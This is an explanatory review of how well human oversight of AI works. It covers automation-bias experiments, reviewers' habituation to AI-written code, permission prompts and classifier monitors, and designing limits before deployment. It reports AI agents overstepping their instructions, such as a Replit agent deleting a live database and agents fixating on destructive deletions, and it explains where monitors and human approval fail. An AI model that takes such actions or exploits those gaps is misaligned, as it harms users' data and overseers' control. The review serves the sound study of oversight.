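*Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

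*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already think. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of everything could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more accurate ones.

### Time pressure

Time pressure could make people follow wrong advice more often, or it could move their answers further towards that advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) could examine both effects because they asked 28 pathology experts for numerical estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts estimated 20 images unaided and, after a two-week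 break, estimated the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The AI also led some experts to incorrect estimates. Rosbach and her co-authors counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right unaided gave an estimate on the wrong side, as the AI had. Nineteen of these reversals happened with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it.

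A likely reason is that hurried experts moved closer to the AI's number. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a roughly similar pattern in an experiment with 485 people solving puzzles. A 30-second limit reduced accuracy, while reliance on the AI stayed strong.

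Rosbach and colleagues didn't test the finding about larger errors statistically, and with only 19 reversals in each condition, it describes only the sample. The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the risk when a correct expert receives wrong advice must be higher. However, some experts might have changed their minds without AI, and there was no second unaided round to check this. The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown differs from a backlog.

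If the pattern holds elsewhere, a catch rate only partly measures the effect of hurrying. The curve assumed earlier has reviewers missing more errors when they hurry, but here the number of reversals stayed the same and the mistakes got larger. In the invented office, rushed reviewers might let through the usual number of wrong payments, but with amounts that are further from correct.

### Experts doing their own work

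Experiments may exaggerate automation bias if the participants have no reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) looked at who took part in nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their jobs, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The evidence was much weaker in the three where experts did a task from their own work. (These groups add up to ten, so the counts are approximate.) In all four studies that found no automation bias, experts did their normal work.

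Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible, and it gives some reason to expect a claims adjuster to check more carefully than an online participant paid a few dollars. But thirteen studies that differ in many ways aren't enough to separate the effect of expertise from that of motivation.

There is also strong evidence against relying on expertise. Even the most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists did far worse at reading mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites an earlier study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. Experience made no detectable difference in the heart-sounds trial, but in the pathology study, more experienced experts moved less towards the AI's number.

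These results suggest that doing one's own work reduces automation bias in some settings but doesn't reliably prevent it. The size of the effect may depend on how easily an expert can check the advice and how convincing the system's record looks. Terms of employment might also matter, since an insurer's contractor who is paid per file knows the work but has much the same incentive to hurry as a crowd worker.

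### Committing to a judgement first

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists class this as cognitive forcing, which covers anything that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision and pushes a person to think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided influential early support for forcing designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. On Mechanical Turk, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups got the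 suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the comparison groups. People in the forcing designs chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% in the comparison groups and 49% among people who answered the same questions without AI. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

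These figures support judgement-first review less strongly than they may seem to, because they pool three designs and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. On the full task, which also required choosing a good replacement, forcing significantly improved results only for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its errors better.

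Judgement-first review didn't help in the heart-sounds trial. Over the whole trial, physicians who answered before seeing the recommendation were no more accurate in their final answers than those who saw it first. In the last block they were less accurate, at 52% against 65%, though with only 24 people in each group this difference might not recur. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing also failed to reduce diagnostic error in a 2014 trial of medical students.

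Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. As the AI got worse, the physicians lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust in the system, even though their unaided accuracy held up. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so when it disagreed with them, they may have concluded that they had misheard. Having reviewers write down their own answer doesn't help much if they then abandon it.

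The two experiments also differ in what a person can do about a disagreement with the AI. In the meals task, a participant could look at the picture again and see a potato that the AI had overlooked. A physician could replay the recording, but would hear the same ambiguous sound that had produced the disagreement. Judgement-first review may therefore work better where something in the file can settle the question, though neither experiment was designed to test this.

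In the claims office, a reviewer could read the file and record "pay" or "refuse" before opening the AI's draft. She would then notice if the software had refused a claim she meant to pay, and the plumber's report could settle the matter. She wouldn't notice that the software had subtracted an excess twice unless she had also worked out the sum herself. Even if recording her answer first doesn't improve her decisions, her employer can compare her first answers with her final ones to see whether the AI is making her better or worse. Schlicker and her co-authors needed such answers to find that the physicians in their study did better alone.

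### Help in the form of a finished answer

The kind of help an AI gives can also affect whether people notice its later mistakes. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbot assistance that gave instructions only, answers only, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, he writes, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. He does not report the size of the effect in the 2026 article.

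According to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked AI that asked people guided questions about possible misinformation to better detection later, when they worked without it, even where the questions slowed them down at first. AI that gave direct answers was more likely to lead people to rely on it.

Both studies concern people doing a task with an AI's help, and reviewing a finished output may be different. But a drafted claims decision is a direct answer, and Spatola's participants came to rely on the chatbot because it was usually right, as most drafts are. The software could instead show the policy's exclusion beside the plumber's report and ask the reviewer whether the leak was sudden or slow. She would have to read the report to answer, which takes longer than approving a letter.

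## How scrutiny changes in real workplaces

Most of the experiments described so far tested people briefly on an unfamiliar system, but a claims reviewer may work with the same software for years. Over that time she may become habituated, meaning that she scrutinises outputs less as she repeats the same approval many times. Habituation develops over many uneventful approvals, whereas automation bias can lead her to follow a wrong suggestion on her first morning.

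A reviewer who starts approving more and checking less may have become habituated, or she may have learned, correctly, that the software is reliable. To tell which, her employer would have to know how often the outputs were wrong, and few employers do. Software teams come closest to having useful records, because code-hosting sites such as GitHub log every review and comment.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

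On GitHub, programmers propose changes to a project's code by opening pull requests, which other people can inspect before anyone merges them. AI coding agents now open pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

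Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in their first tenth and 42.4% in their last. The share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the remaining reviews, still about half of the total at the end, people commented without approving or requesting changes. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

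Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Reviews also came later. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review was 3.9 hours in the earlier half and 13.5 hours in the later half. These figures include the time before a reviewer opened the pull request, so the increase doesn't mean that people read more slowly. Yu and colleagues think growing backlogs are a likely cause, though agents may also have started submitting work at different times of day.

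To check whether reviewers had simply become more lenient, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below approval of the agents' work. The researchers compared monthly averages for the whole group because only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare each person's own reviews.

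So reviewers probably didn't relax about everything. But the study's main weakness is that the same divergence would appear if the AI's code got better while the human code didn't. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and the agents received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more because they had stopped looking closely or because the code had fewer problems.

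The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that someone with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument isn't very convincing, because reviewers usually comment on something they found, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

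The paper's other argument for habituation is stronger. The number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval, and the calendar date hardly did. If better software were the main cause, the date should matter more. However, experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so it's hard to separate the two effects reliably. Some habituation seems likely, but nobody can say how much of the 14.5-point rise it explains.

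### A company that doubled its output

Workload could also reduce scrutiny, even if nobody's trust in the AI changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

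The company roughly met the target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI, which by their main estimate multiplied a given developer's output by 1.46. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

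The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed over the study.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
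| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful review to give, and most of the extra work got a silent approval. By these figures, people at the company commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests in total as before. But the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. (A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read the code closely and find nothing wrong.)

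He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The decline at this company therefore looks more like the result of a shortage of reviewer capacity that affected all pull requests than of reviewers coming to trust AI code more than human code.

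*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The number of human comments per line of code fell for all pull requests, and the rate for human-written code fell to about the rate for AI-written code. Teams typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than human-written ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. A few very productive users of AI may therefore account for much of the gap.

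Open-source projects often record no review of code written by or with AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular projects had no recorded review, and that AI agents wrote 72% of the recorded review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from developers with little ownership of the code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so these figures may overstate how many changes went unread.

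Human reviewers sometimes stop serious harm. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code. One case can't show how often reviewers catch malicious code.

### What flat revert rates can show

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A developer's own share of reverts also didn't rise after she started using AI. If thinner review had let through a lot of bad code, one might expect reverts to have become more common.

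This is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. Developers tend to revert a change when it breaks something visible and undoing it is easier than repairing it, and apparently this didn't become more common relative to output. The company's customers could still have met more failures in total, because reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times. That looks like an improvement only when compared with all pull requests, which rose by about 1.8 times.

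A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. Developers also often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew by 2.6 times, faster than total output, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. They did find that in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

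Light review might help keep the revert rate flat, because people have to find a fault before they can revert the change, and fewer people were reading the code.

The merge rate is even less informative. He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The extra work was still being merged at close to the old rate, but the approval process had changed. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

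### Permission prompts

Programmers who use AI agents also have to approve individual actions. An agent can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and one session may produce hundreds of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

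Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, because the user only has to notice that it isn't what she wanted, while to see the danger in a command she has to work out what it will do.

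Anthropic's experiment with seeded errors is more informative than the approval rates. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

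Every approval of the planted command in this experiment was a mistake, whereas Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether approvals of AI code were mistakes. The fall from 17% to 5% is therefore better evidence that repeated prompting reduces the catch rate, though it isn't conclusive. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the planted prompt at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. They also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about, so developers protecting their own files may catch more bad commands.

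Anthropic also had a reason to publish these results, because it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The classifier caught 89% of the commands in the experiment, but Anthropic's earlier post reported that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. That post describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully, and both posts recommend human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

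Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission prompts. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

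These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and people may not notice how little they read. Still, the answers suggest that attention is selective. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee, who described an agent asking to delete the computer's whole C drive, said he questions such requests and prefers to carry out any justified deletion himself. If most people behave this way, they could pay little attention on average and still check the riskiest actions reasonably well. That may not be reliable, though, since Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command.

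According to Anthropic, 62% of its users have either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users who do this have in effect made a standing rule, quite possibly in the middle of other work and without thinking through which commands it covers. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because a person may click "allow" out of tiredness or to meet a deadline. Software that learned its permissions from such clicks would keep allowing actions that the person may never have properly considered.

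### When a prompt hides what matters

More attention doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the user needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

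Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the request (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt might show a short, familiar command that runs a script but not show that the script deletes files, so a user could read every word without knowing what she was allowing. The missing information limits her ability to tell safe requests from harmful ones, rather than her willingness to refuse.

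Zhong and colleagues also found causes other than users. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software controlling the agent's access contributed to 218. The reports can't show how often approval prompts fail, because people rarely post publicly about a bad command they refused. They do show that a missed error can be serious. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused harm that nobody could fully undo.

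### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

A well-known dispute about very fast human review predates today's AI agents. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 claims for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), was a rule-based algorithm that compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described an allegation that one medical director had rejected 60,000 claims in one month.

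At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. The six-minute check from the invented claims office would take 30,000 hours.

Patients sued, alleging that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors weren't involved in reviewing claims. If that is right, the doctors' approvals were nominal review. Cigna has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argues that the plaintiffs misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

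The 1.2-second average is not enough to settle this dispute. If a mismatch between treatment and diagnosis were enough to decide a claim, a doctor might have nothing to add, and PxDx would be applying a rule that Cigna had made in advance. But then the people who wrote the rule would have exercised the medical judgement, and the doctor's sign-off would mislead patients about who had decided their case.

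In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claims against Cigna for denial of benefits but let them amend those claims, Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He allowed their claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed, which Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) linked to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

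The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. One of the three remaining named plaintiffs dropped out that month, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to give the other two until 29 October 2026 to file their argument for a class action on behalf of other patients. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

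## How judgement is exercised before outputs exist

When a rule decides a case, people have already exercised the judgement that matters in writing the rule. In the invented claims office, a claims manager, a senior adjuster and a lawyer choose which claims the software may handle before it sends its first letter. They also write down what counts as a correct decision, build limits into the code, test the software on past claims, and decide when a person takes over and who can stop the system.

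### Choosing the claims and writing the criteria

A kind of claim suits automation if it is common, adjusters agree on the right answer, and mistakes are easy to put right. Overpaying a burst-pipe claim by £50 is a small mistake, but a wrong refusal may never be put right, because the customer may accept it without complaining. The office therefore keeps its rule that the software can never refuse a claim because of an exclusion.

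Staffing also limits the choice. The five reviewers have 1,800 minutes a day between them. If they handle only difficult claims, at 12 minutes each, they can decide 150 a day, or 120 if they keep a fifth of their time free so that waits stay short. At 120, the software has to decide the other 1,080 of the day's 1,200 claims by itself. The team's size sets that number, regardless of which claims the software handles well, so the office will be tempted to automate claims that a person should decide. If tests support automating fewer claims, the office needs more reviewers.

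The criteria have to be more precise than "pay for sudden leaks". A usable version might have the software pay if the policy was active on the date of the damage, a plumber's report describes a sudden release of water, and the payment equals the invoices minus one excess. Even this leaves hard cases, such as a pipe that corroded for ten years and then burst overnight. Two adjusters can find such gaps by separately applying the draft criteria to the same past claims. Where they disagree, the team has to rewrite the criterion or leave those claims to people.

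### Putting limits in the code

Suppose the office instructs the AI never to pay more than £2,000. The AI has to interpret the instruction and may get it wrong. If the payment system instead rejects any transfer above £2,000 from the AI's account, the AI's interpretation doesn't matter. Similarly, the office can give the AI no means of sending a refusal and can cap how many payments it makes in a day.

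Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 AI agent systems in commercial or public use. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent can open. Fifteen prompt users to approve individual actions, and 14 let users write policies. These policies are mostly plain-language files that the agent interprets. Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

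However, code can enforce only what it can measure. It can compare a payment with £2,000, but it can't determine whether a leak was sudden. Explaining the reasons for a rule to the agent may help where code can't enforce it. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, found this with agents that fixed on one destructive action, such as deleting a database in order to upgrade it. Telling the agent why the action would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it, he said. An office can explain a rule and also enforce what it can in code, in case the explanation fails.

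### How many past claims to check

Before launch, the office runs the software on past claims and adjusters check its drafts. The team first has to decide what error rate it will tolerate, say 1%.

If the software gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen draft is right is 1 − p. The chance that n independent drafts are all right is

(1 − p)^n.

When this chance is below 5%, a clean result would be so unlikely that the office can reject p as too high. The borderline case is

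n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent checks find no error, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 checks with no errors, as Lijo calculated. These would take 30 reviewer hours in the invented office.

The office's present software would fail. It gets 5% of drafts wrong, so 300 drafts would contain about 15 errors, and the chance of finding none is roughly one in five million. On average the adjusters would reach the first error at the 20th draft, after two hours of work, so they could reject a bad system quickly.

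The test often rejects good software, though. Software with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the office tolerates, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error. The office can improve those odds by planning a longer test that permits some errors. For the same confidence, it needs about 474 checks if it permits one error and about 630 if it permits two. It has to choose the number of checks and permitted errors before it sees any results, because an office that keeps drawing new batches of 300 until one has no errors will eventually pass software that is wrong 1% of the time.

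The formula also assumes that the adjusters notice every error. If they catch only a share c of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × c), so adjusters who miss half the errors have shown only that the rate is below 2%. Deciding each claim before seeing the AI's draft would help, because automation bias then can't affect their answers. The team also has to set aside claims for the test that it doesn't use while changing the software. Otherwise, it will be testing how well the software handles problems it has already fixed.

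### When new claims differ from the tested ones

A passing result applies only while new claims resemble the tested ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software gets 0.1% of ordinary claims wrong but 20% of storm claims. If storm claims are 1% of the test, the software's overall error rate is 0.3%, and it has about a 41% chance of passing with no errors. If a storm then raises storm claims to 30% of the day's work, the error rate rises to about 6%, even though the software hasn't changed.

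The 300 tested claims would have included only about three storm claims, far too few to show how well the software handles them. The office has to either test the software separately on 300 storm claims or send all storm claims to people.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models that did about equally well on ordinary test data behaved differently in stress tests that imitated real use. A pass on an earlier test could also become invalid if the policy wording changes, the vendor updates the model, or customers learn which descriptions of a leak get a claim paid automatically.

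### When a person takes over

The office's escalation conditions might include any refusal, any payment above £2,000 and any file without a plumber's report. Good conditions don't rely entirely on the AI's reading of the file. If the AI misreads the plumber's report and records a slow leak in its summary, a second program that reads only the summary won't catch the error.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads only the records can classify both correctly. Adding more monitors of the same records doesn't help. The missing information has to come from outside those records, which in the office could mean comparing each payment with the policy database. Sending every refusal to a person also works, because the person can open the plumber's report.

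The team must then decide who can stop or change the system. In the office, any adjuster may halt automatic payments immediately. The software gets more powers only if the manager and the lawyer both agree and it passes a new test. Li and colleagues argue that designers should specify who may set or revise a system's goal, and that whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and authority to do it properly.

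It makes sense for stopping an agent to be easier than expanding its permissions, because permissions tend to grow. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent's permissions widen each time a user clicks "always allow", and that existing systems have no principled way to narrow them again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which they blame on overly broad settings that let it alter live data during development work. An expiry date on each permission would at least make somebody reconsider it.

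### Approving a plan instead of each step

When an agent's task has many steps, a person can approve the whole plan before the agent begins. Suppose an agent in the invented office is handling a large flood claim and proposes to request a builder's report, compare two quotes, book a drying company and make a first payment. The adjuster reads the plan and postpones the payment until she has seen the builder's report, and the agent does the rest without asking her again. She exercises judgement before any output exists, as a rule-writer does, but her decision covers only this claim.

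Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one that is easier to think about, and users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than individual actions. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often people spot a dangerous plan.

The agent may also have to depart from the plan because, as Wang and colleagues point out, new sub-goals emerge and circumstances change while an agent works. The builder might find asbestos, for example. If the agent can then rewrite the plan freely, the adjuster's approval no longer covers what it does. The code should therefore limit the agent to the actions she approved and send the claim back to her if a different one is needed.

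Even a good plan can go wrong in the details. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an agent can take between checks. If each step is correct with probability at least r when all the earlier steps were correct, then k steps in a row are all correct with probability at least r^k. To keep this at or above a target t, the agent can take at most

k = ln(t) ÷ ln(r)

steps, rounded down. With r at 95% and a target of 50%, that is 13 steps. A claims office would presumably want better odds than a coin toss. For a target of 90%, the limit is two steps, or ten if each step is 99% reliable.

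More frequent checks don't always lower the risk of a failed check. In the paper's 100-step example, each check corrects faulty work 99% of the time. With eight checks, the chance that at least one leaves a fault is up to 3.8%, compared with about 1% for a single check at the end. The 3.8% figure counts any failed check, even if a later one corrects the fault. But a check at the end comes too late if the agent has already paid money that the office can't recover, so Li and colleagues also want a check before any irreversible action.

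### One wrong rule, many wrong letters

Suppose the team in the invented office copied the excess for one type of policy from an old price list, and the true excess is now lower. If this affects 2% of the 1,200 daily decisions, 24 customers a day get too little money, which adds up to 480 customers after 20 working days.

Rushed reviewers could do as much damage. On the catch curve assumed earlier, a team that spends 1.5 minutes on every draft misses about 28 errors a day, or 560 in the same period. Those errors have different causes and are scattered among different kinds of claim, so the office would have to recheck 24,000 letters to find them all. The 480 underpayments have one cause, so once somebody discovers it, the office can correct the rule and search for every policy of that type. Correcting the 480 letters at 15 minutes each would take 120 hours, or four days' work for all five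 reviewers.

Somebody has to discover the mistake first, and a customer who gets £100 too little may never know. The test before launch might not reveal it. A random sample of 300 drafts would almost certainly include some of these policies, since the chance of drawing none is about one in 430. But if adjusters mark the drafts against the team's own criteria, they will mark the wrong payments as correct. It would be better for someone outside the team to check some of the drafts against the policy documents. Sampling real decisions after launch could also expose the mistake, and a low daily cap on the software's decisions would limit the damage in the meantime. If the office had let the software decide only 300 claims a day in the first month, the mistake would have affected about six customers a day.

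### The case for deciding early

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro, a professor of management who specialises in business ethics, writes about governments using AI in crises. He argues that last-minute human intervention is an unreliable safeguard because the people who step in are often slow and inconsistent, and they bring the same biases and gaps in information that the system was meant to address.

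Santoro's example is a police dispatch system that sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. A dispatcher who overrides one recommendation leaves the cause in place and may worsen the service somewhere else. Santoro attributes the problem to the training data, the measures that stand in for risk and how the designers weighed efficiency against fairness. He considers these policy choices that need democratic accountability, and he wants people to make them at the outset. If the system later fails, he would ask why the designers didn't anticipate the failure.

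Santoro also thinks designers can formalise much of what people treat as intuition. Officers looking for a terrorist can't stop every white van, but they may notice one that drives oddly in a particular place at a particular time. If such cues are systematic enough to guide officers, he argues, designers should build them into the model, which can then apply them consistently.

That seems right for cues already recognised and described. It is less convincing for new ones, especially where an attacker can change his behaviour. The dispatch example also depends on later oversight more than the argument suggests, because people discover the bias only after a series of incidents. Santoro accepts some of this, since he wants managers to keep monitoring results to catch unintended consequences early.

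Brandwine, the Amazon engineer, bases his case on how people behave when they repeat the same task. *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026) reports an interview for The Register in which he called people "not terribly consistent". Hembree quotes him more fully, including his comparison of reviewers to emergency-room staff who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. Brandwine says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one.

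Amazon instead relies on what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Its agents have narrow permissions and automated guardrails, and logs record which agent did what on whose behalf. If an agent's script causes an outage, the employee who deployed the agent is still responsible. Brandwine would keep human approval for cases that need it, but he doesn't think it works at high speed.

The fall in catch rate among Anthropic's testers supports his point about repetition. His alternative is harder to judge, because neither he nor Santoro offers data comparing upstream design with review. Making an employee responsible gives her a reason to set up an agent carefully, but it doesn't stop a wrong letter from reaching a customer.

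The companies making this argument also profit from it. Hembree notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each action. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM, which also sell AI, agree with Amazon. Anthropic, another AI seller, advises against requiring manual approval of every action, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*.

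Amazon's practice is more mixed than Brandwine's argument suggests. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers after a run of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

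### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to upstream design is that people write instructions for the circumstances they know and those circumstances then change, as the outdated wiki shows. Like Mitchell and her co-authors, Wang and colleagues doubt that people can specify in advance everything an agent will need. They add that many safety decisions depend on context that a simple rule can't capture. For instance, whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the user works. Having software write the rules doesn't yet solve the problem. In a test of one such tool, AgentSpec, the AI-generated rules covered only about 71% of what was needed.

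Defenders of upstream design can reply that narrow software meets fewer unexpected cases, and that the office can escalate whatever its rules don't cover and revise the rules as it learns. These measures work well for problems that are easy to detect, such as a missing report, but they don't help with a claim that looks ordinary, meets every criterion and still gets the wrong payment.

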